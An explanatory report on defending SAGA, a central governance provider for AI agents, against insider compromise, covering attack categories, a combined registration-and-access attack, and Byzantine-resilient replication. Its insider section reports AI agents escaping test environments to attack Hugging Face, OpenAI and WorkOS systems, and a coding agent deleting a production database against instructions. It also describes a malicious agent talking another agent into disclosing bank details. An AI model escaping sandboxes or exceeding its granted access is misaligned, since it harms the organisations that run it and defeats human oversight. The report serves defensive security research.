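# Monitoring, auditing and Byzantine-resilient replication as protections for a central AI agent governance provider

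## What the central provider does and who counts as an insider

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan and carry out tasks for its owner, often with little supervision. Agents can search mailboxes, book meetings and file expense reports, and some of these tasks involve dealing with other people's agents. Some designs govern this contact through a central service, the provider, which records who owns each agent and decides which agents may contact each other. Users depend on the provider to do this faithfully, but someone who takes over part of it from the inside could let a blocked agent through or shut out a legitimate one, and users might never notice.

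There are three main ways to guard against a compromised provider. Server-side monitoring compares the provider's network traffic with the contents of its database. In client-side auditing, a user sends the provider test requests whose correct answers the user already knows. Byzantine-resilient replication runs the provider on several servers that must agree on each operation, so that a limited number of malicious servers cannot change the result. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) designs and compares versions of all three for SAGA, a governance architecture from Northeastern University.

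### Why agents need a registry and access decisions

An agent that receives a request from a stranger has to know who the stranger acts for and whether its own owner wants the contact. The agent's language model cannot reliably determine this. Laws and colleagues staged an expense claim in which a malicious agent, Mallory, asked Bob's agent for Bob's conference trip receipts, email address and bank account number "for reimbursement". Bob's agent supplied all of it in response to this plausible request, so Mallory did not need to break any encryption.

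The common protocols for agent communication leave this problem largely unsolved. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed the main standards and found that Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents discover each other and protects their published descriptions with signatures, but leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, excludes identity from its scope by design. A registry with access control fills the gap by tying each agent to a person who can answer for it and letting owners decide in advance who may approach their agents. It does not make the agents harder to deceive, and an agent that has been allowed in can still ask for a bank account number.

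### How Alice's calendar agent reaches Bob's

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users control their agents through a provider. For example, Alice may want her calendar agent to arrange a meeting with Bob's.

Both users first register with the provider. Alice gives her email address as her identifier, chooses a passphrase and generates two signing keys, a private one that only she holds and a public one that others can use to check her signatures. An external certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to her email address. The provider then asks an outside identity service to confirm that Alice is a real person. If the service confirms this, the provider stores her certificate and a hash of her passphrase (a one-way fingerprint) in its user registry. The identity check is meant to stop agents from registering more agents by themselves.

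Next, each user registers an agent. Bob gives his agent a name and states the device, IP address and port at which others can reach it. He also generates three kinds of key pairs: one pair for encrypted connections, one long-term pair for access control, and a batch of one-time pairs. He sends the public keys to the provider and leaves the private keys with the agent. The provider verifies Bob's signatures, checks that no other agent has the same identifier or address, and stores the record in its agent registry. It then signs the record and returns the signature to Bob as proof of registration.

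Bob also submits a contact policy, a list of rules on who may contact his agent and how often. Each rule pairs a pattern with a budget, the number of one-time keys that a matching agent may obtain. In the sample policy from Syros and colleagues, Alice's calendar agent has a budget of 15, any calendar agent at her company has 10, and any agent at the company has 25. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules, but the most specific one applies, so it gets 15. An agent that matches no rule gets no keys, and Bob can block a particular agent by setting its budget to −1.

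Alice's agent now asks the provider for access to Bob's. The provider looks up Bob's policy and checks that Alice's agent has some budget left. It lowers the budget by one and returns Bob's certificate, his agent's address and public keys, and a single one-time key. Syros and colleagues chose to release only one key at a time so that an attacker who hijacks Alice's agent cannot stockpile them.

Alice's agent verifies Bob's signatures, connects directly to Bob's agent, and presents the one-time key together with the provider's signature on its own registration. The two agents compute a shared secret with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Let x be the private half of Bob's one-time key and y the private half of the long-term access control key of Alice's agent. The public halves are gˣ and gʸ, where g is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Bob's agent raises gʸ to the power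 x, Alice's agent raises gˣ to the power y, and both get gˣʸ. The provider has seen only gˣ and gʸ, and under the method's standard assumption nobody can feasibly compute gˣʸ from those two.

Bob's agent derives an encryption key from the shared secret and uses it to encrypt an access token for Alice's agent. The token contains a random number, its issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests, and the public access control key of Alice's agent. The public key ties the token to Alice's agent, so Bob's agent will reject the token if another agent steals and presents it.

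After this point, the agents talk to each other without the provider. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request, and Bob's agent checks that the token is still valid. In a test conversation published by Laws and colleagues, Alice's agent needed three messages to agree on Tuesday at 11:30 and book the meeting. Syros and colleagues limited each token to ten requests when they timed complete tasks, which would be more than enough for this conversation.

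If a token allows Q requests, then m requests take m/Q visits to the provider, rounded up. A larger Q saves time, but it also lets a hijacked agent send more requests before it has to return to the provider. With a budget of 15 keys and Q = 10, Alice's agent can send at most 150 requests before Bob has to renew its allowance.

### What users sign and what they take on trust

Bob signs some of the data in this exchange himself. He signs a statement containing his agent's identifier, address and two long-term public keys, along with the provider's public key. He also signs each one-time key together with the agent's identifier. Alice's agent checks all of these signatures, so the provider could substitute a false address or a key of its own only by forging Bob's signature, which requires his private key.

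This protection has limits. The signed statement carries no date or version number, so the signature alone would not reveal that the provider had handed out an address Bob had since replaced. In a real deployment, the certificate authority would also have to be independent of the provider, because anyone who controlled the authority could certify a new key under Bob's email address and sign a false record with that key. Syros and colleagues specify an external authority in the protocol, but their implementation ran it as part of the provider.

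The contact policy has weaker protection. Bob sends it to the provider along with everything else, but his signature, as the paper defines it, does not cover the policy. The conference slides for *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) instead list the policy among the things that a user "specifies & signs". This discrepancy matters less than it seems to, because a signature would reveal a change only to a party that reads the policy, and in SAGA only the provider reads it when a request comes in. Alice's agent never sees the policy, and Bob's agent checks the one-time key and the provider's signature without consulting the policy again.

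| What the agents rely on | Who vouches for it | Who else checks it during contact |
|---|---|---|
| Address and long-term keys of Bob's agent | Bob, by signature | Alice's agent |
| Each one-time key | Bob, by signature | Alice's agent |
| Registration of Alice's agent | The provider, by signature | Bob's agent checks the signature only |
| The check that Alice is a real person | The provider | Nobody |
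| Bob's contact policy and the remaining budget | The provider | Nobody |
| Bob's order to deactivate his agent | The provider | Nobody |

The last three rows contain most of the functions that make SAGA a governance system rather than a directory, and they depend on trust in the provider alone. Syros and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly. In their threat model, the provider is at worst "honest-but-curious", meaning that it may study the data and traffic it sees but still follows the protocol. They also assumed that nobody can tamper with the two registries.

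Their security tests fit this model because all eight attacks they implemented start from a malicious agent, such as one that presents an expired token or impersonates another agent. SAGA blocked seven of them outright. In the eighth, the attacker held a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long the attacker could use it. Syros and colleagues also modeled the protocol formally and proved that registration and communication are authenticated and that communication stays secret, even if an attacker can intercept and fabricate any message on the network. These results are useful, but they don't address whether the provider obeys Bob's policy.

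Laws and colleagues drop the assumption that the provider behaves as intended. In their model, an attacker controls parts of the provider and can use them to forge, alter or discard messages. The consequences include unauthorised contact and agents that nobody can trace to a human owner.

### The controller, the database and their replicas

Laws and colleagues divide the provider into a controller and a database. The database stores the user and agent registries. The controller contains a protocol manager, which exchanges messages with users and agents, and an access control engine, which decides whether a policy permits a given contact. When Alice's agent asks to contact Bob's agent, the protocol manager takes the request, the database supplies Bob's policy and the remaining budget, the engine returns a decision, and the protocol manager releases a one-time key or refuses. An attacker who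 controls only one of these parts can still cause a wrong decision, since even an uncompromised engine will decide wrongly if the database supplies a false policy.

A provider on a single machine would also depend on that machine continuing to run. If it stopped, agents could keep using the tokens they held, but nobody could obtain a new one. The usual remedy is to run several replicas, which are servers that hold the same state and provide the same service. Every replica keeps a log of commands and executes them in the same order. If the commands are deterministic and the replicas start from the same state, they end up with the same registries and give the same answers.

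The hard part is keeping the logs identical when servers fail. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, which was designed to be easier to understand than earlier methods. In Raft, the replicas elect one of themselves as leader. The leader receives each command, adds it to its own log and sends it to the other replicas, called followers. Once a majority of the replicas have stored the command, the leader treats it as committed, executes it and answers the client. If the leader stops sending messages, the followers hold an election, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the replicas to take over.

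A quorum is the number of replicas that must agree before an operation counts as decided. In Raft, the quorum is a simple majority. A group of 2f+1 replicas can lose f and still have a majority of f+1, so three servers tolerate one failure and five tolerate two.

Majorities also protect past decisions. Any two groups of f+1 replicas must share at least one member, because there are only 2f+1 replicas in total. Any majority that elects a new leader therefore includes a replica that stored the latest committed command. That replica votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own, so the command survives the change of leader.

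All of this assumes crash faults, in which a server stops working but never sends false information. Ongaro and Ousterhout guarantee safety only when there are no Byzantine faults. A Byzantine fault is any deviation from the protocol. The server may stop, return invented answers, send conflicting information to two other servers, or work correctly for months and then send false results to one particular user. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, name both software errors and attacks as causes, so the fault need not be malicious. Raft's followers rely on their leader to follow the protocol, so adding more followers does not protect against a leader that sends false information.

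For SAGA, Laws and colleagues use two separate Raft groups, with 2f+1 replicas for the controller and 2g+1 for the database. A large provider can also split its registries into shards, each with its own replicas and a share of the users and agents.

The sources disagree about how much of this existed before 2026. Laws and colleagues write that SAGA offered design ideas for fault tolerance and sharding but no implementation, so they built their own on RethinkDB, an existing replicated database. But the conference slides report throughput for Raft groups of three and five servers, and a capacity of about 270 million agents on seven shards. The slides may describe work that was never added to the public code. Either way, the replication is Raft-style, and SAGA still depends on a trusted provider.

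### Who counts as an insider

An insider here is anyone or anything that can use legitimate or stolen access from within the infrastructure to make part of the provider deviate from its protocol.

The provider's own staff are the obvious insiders. Engineers can change the controller's code, and administrators can write to the database directly. If the provider runs on a public cloud, the cloud company's employees are also insiders, because they control the underlying machines. Laws and colleagues regard both private and public clouds as exposed to insider threats, so moving from one to the other changes who the insiders are but does not eliminate the threat.

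An outsider who steals an administrator's password or access key gains the same powers, and so also counts as an insider. Someone who steals Alice's passphrase does not, because it only lets them act as Alice. SAGA is designed on the assumption that this second kind of theft does not happen, and none of the defences against a malicious provider would help with it.

An attacker may also be another customer of the same cloud company. Cloud companies run different customers' programs on the same physical machine, usually in containers meant to keep them apart. An attacker who rents space on the right machine may be able to infer another customer's secrets from how the shared hardware behaves, which is known as a side-channel attack. Software flaws can give attackers more direct access. Laws and colleagues cite three published vulnerabilities, catalogued in 2019, 2023 and 2024, that allow attackers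 to gain privileges they should not have.

The newest kind of insider is a software agent that already runs inside the infrastructure. OpenAI documented such a case in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, one of them an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Working as agents, the models escaped the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a store for software packages. They then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's own internal research infrastructure. There had been warning signs. In May agents had used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with each other, and in early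 July they had compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI describes the behaviour as an unintended by-product of the models trying to solve their test problems.

An agent can do similar damage with access it was given on purpose. Laws and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's entire production database, against explicit instructions. Neither case involved an agent registry, and little can be inferred from them about how often a provider would face this. But they do show that an insider need not be a person with a motive. It makes little difference to a provider's users whether an administrator or a runaway agent rewrote the contact policies, and the definition of a Byzantine fault covers both.

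The number of servers an insider controls matters more than who the insider is. Laws and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at most f of the 2f+1 controller replicas and at most g of the 2g+1 database replicas, though the leaders may be among them. These limits are plausible only if the replicas fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that each server have a different administrator and root password, and run different implementations of the service and the operating system. Few organisations are likely to go that far. If one administrator can log in to all three replicas of a controller, a thief with that administrator's password can compromise all three, which exceeds the assumed limit of one.

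## What a compromised provider can do

In Raft, the leader answers the clients, so an attacker who controls only the leader can send false answers even while the other replicas hold the correct records. Laws and colleagues sorted what such an attacker could do to SAGA into six categories: blocking access to the system, admitting users without an identity check, extracting private data, blocking revocation and updates, allowing forbidden contact, and blocking permitted contact.

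They then carried out 16 attacks that cover all six. Seven start from the protocol manager, two from the access control engine and seven from the database. By their count, eight mainly break integrity, making the provider's records or decisions wrong. Six break availability, denying service to a legitimate user or agent, and two break confidentiality, exposing private information to someone who should not have it.

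### Attacks on registration

A malicious protocol manager can break availability for Alice by changing her passphrase when she signs up, before passing it to the database. The provider then rejects her when she tries to log in. She may also be unable to register again, because SAGA allows one account per person and the corrupted record already counts as hers. A malicious database can similarly break availability by discarding her record and reporting that it saved it.

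The protocol manager can also register users it should reject. Suppose Mallory, who owns a malicious agent, submits a registration. The protocol manager never calls the outside identity service, and the provider creates her account as if she had passed the check. Her agents can now act, and nobody can trace them to a real person, which is a failure of integrity.

Laws and colleagues list the protocol manager as the only component that can do this, which seems too narrow. A malicious database could add a user record containing Mallory's certificate and a hash of her passphrase. An honest protocol manager would then accept her login and register her agents, because it looks users up in that database.

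*OpenAgenet* (2026) describes a registry in which registrar nodes forward applications to a root platform. The root must verify the identity, authorisation and signatures again instead of accepting the registrar's conclusion. This protects against a bad registrar, but a compromised root could still forge its own proofs or block publication.

Registration also gives the provider private data. In the third category, which breaches confidentiality, the protocol manager copies Alice's email address and passphrase to a file that the attacker can collect, while her registration otherwise proceeds normally. The database receives only a hash of the passphrase, and the database attack that Laws and colleagues ran took only the email address. An attacker with Alice's passphrase can log in as her and try the same passphrase on other services. The attacker would also need her private signing key to register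 a new agent in her name, but apparently not to change her contact policies, because her signature does not cover them.

### Attacks on updates and revocation

Suppose Bob notices abusive requests from Mallory's agent and sets its budget to −1. The protocol manager drops his update but reports that it succeeded. Bob has no reason to try again, and Mallory's agent keeps receiving keys. The same attack works if Bob asks the provider to deactivate his own agent. He may then believe his agent is out of service while others can still find it.

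A malicious database can apply Bob's update to the wrong agent and report success. Bob's agent then keeps its old policy, while another agent gets a policy its owner never chose. Such attacks break integrity. They can also break availability, because Bob's agent eventually becomes unreachable if his new keys never reach the registry.

### Attacks on contact between agents

All three components can allow forbidden contact, which breaks integrity. In the simplest case, the access control engine approves a request from Mallory's agent regardless of Bob's policy. The protocol manager cannot distinguish this approval from a legitimate decision, so it releases a one-time key.

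The database can produce the same result by altering Bob's policy only in the copy it sends to the controller. The stored policy stays correct, so an administrator who inspected it later would find nothing wrong.

The protocol manager can also give Mallory's agent all of Bob's one-time keys at once. Bob's signature on each key names his own agent but not the agent that may use the key, so Mallory's agent can use them all. If Bob had uploaded 100 keys and each token allowed ten requests, Mallory's agent could send 1,000 requests without returning to the provider. Blocking Mallory's agent at the provider would not stop these requests, because the provider applies a block only when an agent asks for a key. To make the keys useless, Bob's agent would have to delete their private halves.

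A malicious database can leak the same keys to an outsider. The outsider would still need a registered agent, because Bob's agent also requires the provider's signature on the caller's registration.

The same three components can block permitted contact, which breaks availability. In one of the five attacks of this kind, the protocol manager counts a single contact as several. If Alice's agent has a budget of 15 keys and each contact uses five, the budget runs out after three contacts. In other attacks, the engine refuses a permitted request, or the database deletes all of Bob's one-time keys when he registers his agent. Alice cannot easily tell these attacks from an ordinary refusal because she never sees Bob's policy.

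### How likely these attacks are

The experiment shows that SAGA has no defence against a component that breaks the rules, but very little about how often this would happen. For the database attacks, Laws and colleagues placed a proxy, a program that relays messages, in front of a correctly working RethinkDB node and had it alter the traffic in both directions. The controller receives the same false answers that a malicious database would send, so this is a fair test of what follows a compromise, but it skips the work of taking over a database server and changing its behaviour without the administrators noticing.

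Two of the three researchers, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, also helped design SAGA. They know where the design lacks checks, so they are well placed to find attacks, but they were also proposing defences and had an interest in problems that those defences could solve. The three researchers' list contains only attacks that succeeded, so it gives no success rate. They also chose which attacks to write, so the split of seven, two and seven doesn't indicate which component a real attacker would choose.

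Breach statistics give a rough idea of how often insiders are involved in breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Insiders played a part in 12% of them, often by mistake. Verizon attributes just under 4% of breaches to staff who knowingly misused their access, most commonly for convenience, for example by emailing company data to a personal account to work from home.

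These figures do not transfer directly to an agent registry. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party, so it would not count a provider silently dropping Bob's update. Verizon also classifies an outside criminal with a stolen administrator password as external, but SAGA's attacker model includes that person as an insider. The figures are also shares of known breaches, so they do not measure how likely a particular provider is to suffer one.

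Two incidents from 2026 are closer to the case of a central governance provider for AI agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a configuration error that gave anyone on the internet read and write access to the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The exposed data included 1.5 million access credentials, which would have let an attacker impersonate any agent on the platform. Moltbook's first fix protected the sensitive tables, but Wiz could still edit existing posts. An outsider could therefore do much of what a malicious database operator could, without bribing an employee or stealing a password.

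The other incident involved WorkOS, which sells login and access control services for apps and agents. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an AI agent escaped from a security researcher's test environment and entered an internal sales tool through a weak credential. It first gained access on October 25 and had already copied records in bulk when an employee noticed unusual activity on October 30. The agent obtained customer contact details and excerpts from support conversations, but WorkOS found that the incident affected only data in its sales and support systems. This is evidence that attackers can get inside such companies, but not that they can reach the systems that make access decisions.

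### A combined attack from start to finish

Laws and colleagues point out that admitting an unverified user does more harm when the provider also ignores contact policies. Their 16 attacks run the two kinds separately, but SAGA's protocol shows how a malicious protocol manager could join them:

1. Mallory obtains a certificate for an email address that she controls and registers as a user. The protocol manager skips the identity check and creates her account.
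2. She registers an agent. Her signatures are valid, and the provider signs the agent's record with its real key.
3. Her agent asks to contact Bob's. No rule in Bob's policy matches, so the access control engine correctly refuses. The protocol manager ignores the refusal and sends her agent Bob's address, public keys and a one-time key.
4. Her agent connects to Bob's, which checks her certificates, the provider's signature and the one-time key. Everything is valid, so Bob's agent issues an access token.
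5. Her agent asks for Bob's bank account number. In the staged expense claim, Bob's agent gave it in its first reply.
6. Bob discovers what happened and tries to block her agent. The protocol manager discards his update and confirms it.

The whole sequence requires only one compromised component and no forged signatures. If Bob tries to find out who is responsible, he finds only an email address with no verified person behind it. He can still stop the contact without the provider's help by uninstalling his agent from his device, but he then loses the use of the agent.

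Bob's agent could keep its own copy of the contact policy and turn Mallory away at step 4. This would help, but Laws and colleagues note that she would still have Bob's contact details and a one-time key, and could try again under another identity. Without an identity check, she can create as many identities as she likes.

The attack can also work when the provider follows Bob's policy exactly. If an attacker also controlled the certificate authority, which Syros and colleagues ran inside the provider in their prototype, Mallory could get a certificate for an address at Bob's company. A rule that admits any agent from the company would then match, and the access control engine would correctly approve her request given the information it had.

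### Which harms can be undone

Once someone detects an attack, the operator can stop further damage by replacing the compromised component with a clean copy. How much of the earlier damage the operator can repair depends on the attack. The table summarises the analysis by Laws and colleagues, with additions from SAGA's protocol.

| Attack category | Components that can mount it | What the operator can repair | What remains |
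|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking access to the system | Protocol manager, database | The user's account, sometimes only by hand | Time without access |
| Admitting users without an identity check | Protocol manager, and probably the database | The user registry, after new checks | Past actions that nobody can trace |
| Extracting private data | Protocol manager, database | Nothing that has already leaked | The attacker's copy |
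| Blocking revocation and updates | Protocol manager, database | The policy or agent status | Contact that the old settings allowed |
| Allowing forbidden contact | All three | The access rules | Anything the victim's agent disclosed or did |
| Blocking permitted contact | All three | The connection | Missed deadlines and failed tasks |

Lost or corrupted records are generally easier to repair than their consequences. If the database discarded Alice's registration, she can register again. If it stored a corrupted one, someone has to confirm who she is and remove the bad record, and SAGA's protocol has no step for this.

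Unverified users are harder to remove because their records look like everyone else's. The operator would have to ask all users to re-verify or compare the registry with the identity service's own data. By then, other agents may have come to rely on the unverified users. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) argues that monitoring cannot fully repair a network once it has admitted an illegitimate participant as a trusted node. The paper discusses agent networks in general and does not test SAGA, but its argument fits the combined attack, in which every later check relies on the false registration.

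The distinction affects how fast a defence has to work. If Bob finds out after an hour that the provider ignored his update, he can submit it again, and the loss is limited to what happened in that hour. Finding out even a minute after his bank account number leaked would not undo the leak, because Mallory's agent needed only one request to get the number. Preventing leaks and forbidden contact therefore matters much more than discovering them afterwards, while prompt detection may be enough for a blocked meeting request.

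### One victim or everyone

An attacker can direct most of these attacks at every user or at a single one. Requests to contact an agent carry the identifiers of both agents, so a malicious protocol manager can check for Bob's name and treat him differently. Updates and logins also identify the user.

Indiscriminate attacks are more likely to attract attention than targeted ones. If the provider refused a large share of all contact requests, many users would see their agents fail and some would complain. But if it refused only requests from Alice's agent to Bob's, they might blame a wrong setting. Suppressing Bob's update would be even harder to notice, because he would receive a confirmation and everyone else's updates would work.

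Two categories of attack affect more than the user whose request the provider mishandles. If the provider skips Mallory's identity check, Bob's account is unaffected, but his agent and every other agent she can contact are at risk. When the provider steals private data, the number of users affected depends on which component is malicious. A malicious database can copy all the stored email addresses at once, while a malicious protocol manager collects passphrases one at a time as users register and log in.

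Laws and colleagues tested their detection methods only against indiscriminate attacks, in which a malicious controller corrupted each request with a fixed probability, regardless of the user or agent involved. A runaway software agent or a crude saboteur might behave like this, but an attacker who wants one user's bank details has good reason not to tamper with other users' requests.

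## Replication that tolerates malicious servers

Byzantine-resilient replication removes Raft's requirement that every replica follow the protocol, but it needs more servers and more rounds of voting. If it works, a malicious replica can't change the provider's decisions, so protection doesn't depend on someone discovering the damage afterwards.

### How one lying server breaks Raft

Suppose three replicas, A, B and C, run the provider under Raft, and Bob sends an update that blocks Mallory's agent. An attacker who controls the leader, A, can send Bob's update to B and a different one to C. Both followers store and confirm what they receive, because followers in Raft do not compare the contents of their logs with each other. B and C now hold different policies for Bob's agent, and A reports to Bob that his update succeeded.

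A malicious follower can also do damage. Suppose A and B are honest and C is not. A sends Bob's update to both followers, and C confirms it without storing it. A counts itself and C as a majority, commits the update and reports success to Bob. If the network then cuts A off before the update reaches B, B and C hold an election. C votes for B, which becomes leader without having received the update. The committed update is lost even though A and B followed the protocol. *T-RBFT* (2026) lists conflicting messages from a leader and false confirmations from a follower among the ways Raft fails. *TRM-Raft* (2026) adds lies about elections. For example, C could vote for both A and B, and each would count two votes out of three, enough to win.

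These attacks succeed because two majorities among three replicas may have only one member in common. Raft relies on that member to carry past decisions from one majority to the next, and in these attacks that member is malicious. Adding replicas does not help, because two majorities among 2f+1 replicas may still share only one member. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a single corrupt replica as enough to break protocols of this type.

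Small repairs to Raft have not worked well either. *Blockchain Consensus Protocols in the Wild* (2017) examined Tangaroa, a version of Raft meant to tolerate Byzantine faults. Any replica could nominate itself as leader, so a malicious one could rush to win the election and then do nothing. Tangaroa also kept Raft's message pattern without adding the rounds needed to contain a malicious leader, so honest replicas could commit conflicting commands.

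### Why one liar requires four servers

Let n be the number of replicas and f the largest number that may be malicious. The service has to proceed after n − f answers, because the f malicious replicas may never answer. However, the silent replicas may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case f of the answers could come from malicious replicas, leaving only n − 2f honest answers. Castro and Liskov require these to outnumber the f false ones, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. The service therefore needs at least 3f + 1 replicas.

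The quorum is then n − f = 2f+1 replicas. Any two quorums have 4f+2 members between them, counting shared members twice, but only 3f+1 replicas exist, so at least f+1 replicas belong to both. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest. An honest replica never votes for two conflicting versions of the same decision, so only one version can get a quorum.

To tolerate one malicious server, the system uses four replicas and a quorum of three. Any two quorums share at least two replicas, at least one of which must be honest.

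| Replicas | Quorum | Smallest overlap | Can one liar cause conflicting decisions? | Can one silent replica stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | No | No |

The middle row shows why a provider cannot rely on three replicas that must all agree. Requiring unanimity would protect against false votes from a single malicious replica, but that replica could deny service to every user by not voting.

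### One contact request from start to finish

Tendermint is a widely used protocol built on this rule. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of its design, traces it from a 2014 proposal to CometBFT, the software that now runs it on several blockchains. Tendermint's replicas take turns as proposer instead of holding elections. Each replica calculates the fixed order for itself, so a malicious replica cannot take the role out of turn.

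Suppose four replicas, S1 to S4, each run the whole provider with equal votes. S4 is malicious, and it is S1's turn to propose. Alice's agent wants to contact Bob's:

1. **Request.** Alice's agent sends a signed request. The replica that receives it passes it on to the others.
2. **Propose.** S1 puts the request into a block, an ordered batch of commands, and sends the block to the other replicas.
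3. **Prevote.** Each replica checks that the block is valid and sends the others a signed prevote for it. A replica that receives no valid block in time prevotes for "nil", meaning no block.
4. **Precommit.** A replica that has collected three prevotes for the block sends a signed precommit and locks on the block, which restricts how it may vote later.
5. **Commit.** A replica that has collected three precommits for the block treats it as final. It then executes the request: it reads Bob's policy, lowers the budget of Alice's agent from 15 to 14, and selects one of Bob's one-time keys.
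6. **Reply.** Each replica sends its own signed answer to Alice's agent, which accepts a result once enough answers match.

S4 can refuse to vote, but the other three still form a quorum. When its turn to propose comes, S4 can send block X to S1 and block Y to S2 and S3. Even if it then votes for both, X gets only two votes, while Y can get three. If S4 sends a different block to each replica, no block gets three votes, the round times out and the next proposer takes over. S4 can also propose a request from Mallory's agent. The honest replicas will put it in order like any other, but each will then check Bob's policy for itself and refuse the request.

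The second round of voting is necessary because a round can end with S1 having enough votes to commit a block while S2 and S3 have timed out. Locks prevent S2 and S3 from later committing a different block. If a block has committed, at least three replicas sent precommits for it, and at least two of those are honest and have locked on it. A rival block could then win votes only from the one remaining honest replica and S4, one short of the three it needs.

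A replica gives up its lock only if it receives a quorum of prevotes for another block from a round at least as recent as its lock. Such a quorum cannot form after a commit. If no block has committed, the rule lets replicas locked on different blocks reach agreement again. To help, a proposer puts forward the latest block for which it received a quorum of prevotes and cites the round of those prevotes.

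Researchers separate the resulting guarantees into safety and liveness. Safety means that no two honest replicas ever commit conflicting blocks. It depends on the number of malicious replicas and the security of the signatures, but not on timing, so it holds even if the network delays messages for hours. Liveness means that requests eventually complete, which requires the network to eventually deliver messages within a bounded time. Tendermint lengthens its timeouts each round so that they eventually exceed the actual delays.

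No protocol of this kind can guarantee both safety and liveness on a network with unlimited delays, so some timing assumption is unavoidable. It is much better to need that assumption for liveness than for safety. Castro and Liskov criticise earlier systems that relied on timing for safety, because an attacker could slow down honest replicas until the others expelled them as faulty, which is generally easier than breaking into them. During a bad network failure, a Tendermint-style provider would stop issuing keys. Alice could not start new contacts, but Bob's block on Mallory's agent would still hold.

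### The number of messages

Tendermint's voting takes many more messages than Raft's. A Raft leader with two followers sends each the command, receives two confirmations and tells each follower that the command has committed, which takes six messages. In the Tendermint example, S1 sends three copies of the block, and each of the four replicas then sends a prevote and a precommit to the three others. That makes 27 messages if the replicas communicate directly. To tolerate three faults, Raft needs seven replicas and 18 messages, while Tendermint needs ten replicas and 189 messages.

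If n is the number of servers, the number of messages generally grows in proportion to n under Raft and to n² in a round of Tendermint. Tendermint may need up to about n rounds after a run of failures, so its worst case is n³. According to Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, the worst case for Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, is n⁴.

Newer protocols reduce this in several ways:

- **Collecting votes centrally.** In HotStuff, replicas send their votes to the leader, which combines them into a quorum certificate, a proof that a quorum voted the same way. The number of messages per step then grows only with n. Some versions merge the votes into a single short signature, but this no longer shows who signed, which makes it harder to hold a liar to account.
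- **Forwarding fewer votes.** Semantic Gossip, an addition to Tendermint, stops passing on votes that a quorum has made redundant and bundles the rest. In tests it cut the messages each replica received by about 35% with 32 replicas and 80% with 128. A provider with four to ten replicas would probably save less.
- **Skipping a step.** Fast Byzantine Paxos saves one round of messages but requires 5f+1 replicas and larger quorums. Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, simulated 16 replicas spread over all continents and found that waiting for the larger quorum could cancel out the gain.
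- **Using trusted hardware.** A small tamper-resistant component in each replica can refuse to certify two conflicting messages for the same step. Combined with signatures, this makes 2f+1 replicas sufficient, so three could tolerate one liar. The guarantee then also depends on the hardware being secure.

### SAGA-BFT and its controller

Laws and colleagues designed SAGA-BFT, a version of SAGA, on these principles. It keeps SAGA's database and controller separate and makes each Byzantine-resilient. To tolerate f malicious database replicas and g malicious controller replicas, the provider needs 3f+1 database servers and 3g+1 controller servers. Tolerating one of each takes eight servers, compared with the six that Raft needs to tolerate one crash in each.

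The database is easier to replicate than the controller, because developers have already built databases on top of Tendermint. Laws and colleagues used one called BigchainDB, in which the replicas must agree on every update to the registries before it takes effect. No such ready-made product exists for the controller. Every replica would have to run its access control logic, protocol management and changes of state, and the replicas would have to agree on the results. Laws and colleagues suggest adapting PBFT for this, but their benchmarks replicated only the database, so SAGA-BFT's controller is still a design whose performance nobody has measured.

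Replicas agree only if they compute the same thing from the same input. If each controller replica dated a record by its own clock, four honest replicas could produce four different records. Castro and Liskov let the leader propose a value such as the time, and the other replicas check that it is acceptable. If one replica's choice is not good enough, the leader collects values from 2f+1 replicas, and every replica applies the same rule to them, such as taking the median.

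The controller also has to call other services, such as the one that confirms that Alice is a real person. If only one replica calls the service and the others rely on its report, a malicious replica can get Mallory admitted by reporting a false confirmation. If all four replicas call the service separately, they may get different answers. It would help if the service signed its answers, because one replica could then fetch an answer and the others could verify the signature.

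Calls to the database cause a similar problem. If four controller replicas each send it a request to lower Alice's budget by one, a naive database would reduce the budget from 15 to 11 instead of 14. *Aegean*, a proposal for replicating services that call one another, notes that protocols such as PBFT do not directly apply to these services, because the protocols were designed for a client and a single service.

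*Heraclius* (Lovejoy, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2025), a prototype payments database built by staff at the US Federal Reserve, has a comparable structure. One set of replicated clusters deals with clients and another stores the data. Each cluster sends its decisions with a quorum certificate, which the receiving cluster checks before acting. Looking up a single value takes three rounds of agreement: one in the cluster that receives the request, one in the cluster that holds the data, and one in the first cluster again to approve the reply. A complete SAGA-BFT would need some equivalent of this exchange.

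### What the agents must check

Voting among the replicas doesn't protect Alice's agent if it accepts the first answer it receives. Under PBFT, a client waits for f+1 identical answers with valid signatures from different replicas. At most f replicas give false answers, so at least one of those f+1 answers is honest. With four replicas, Alice's agent would need two matching answers and each replica's public key.

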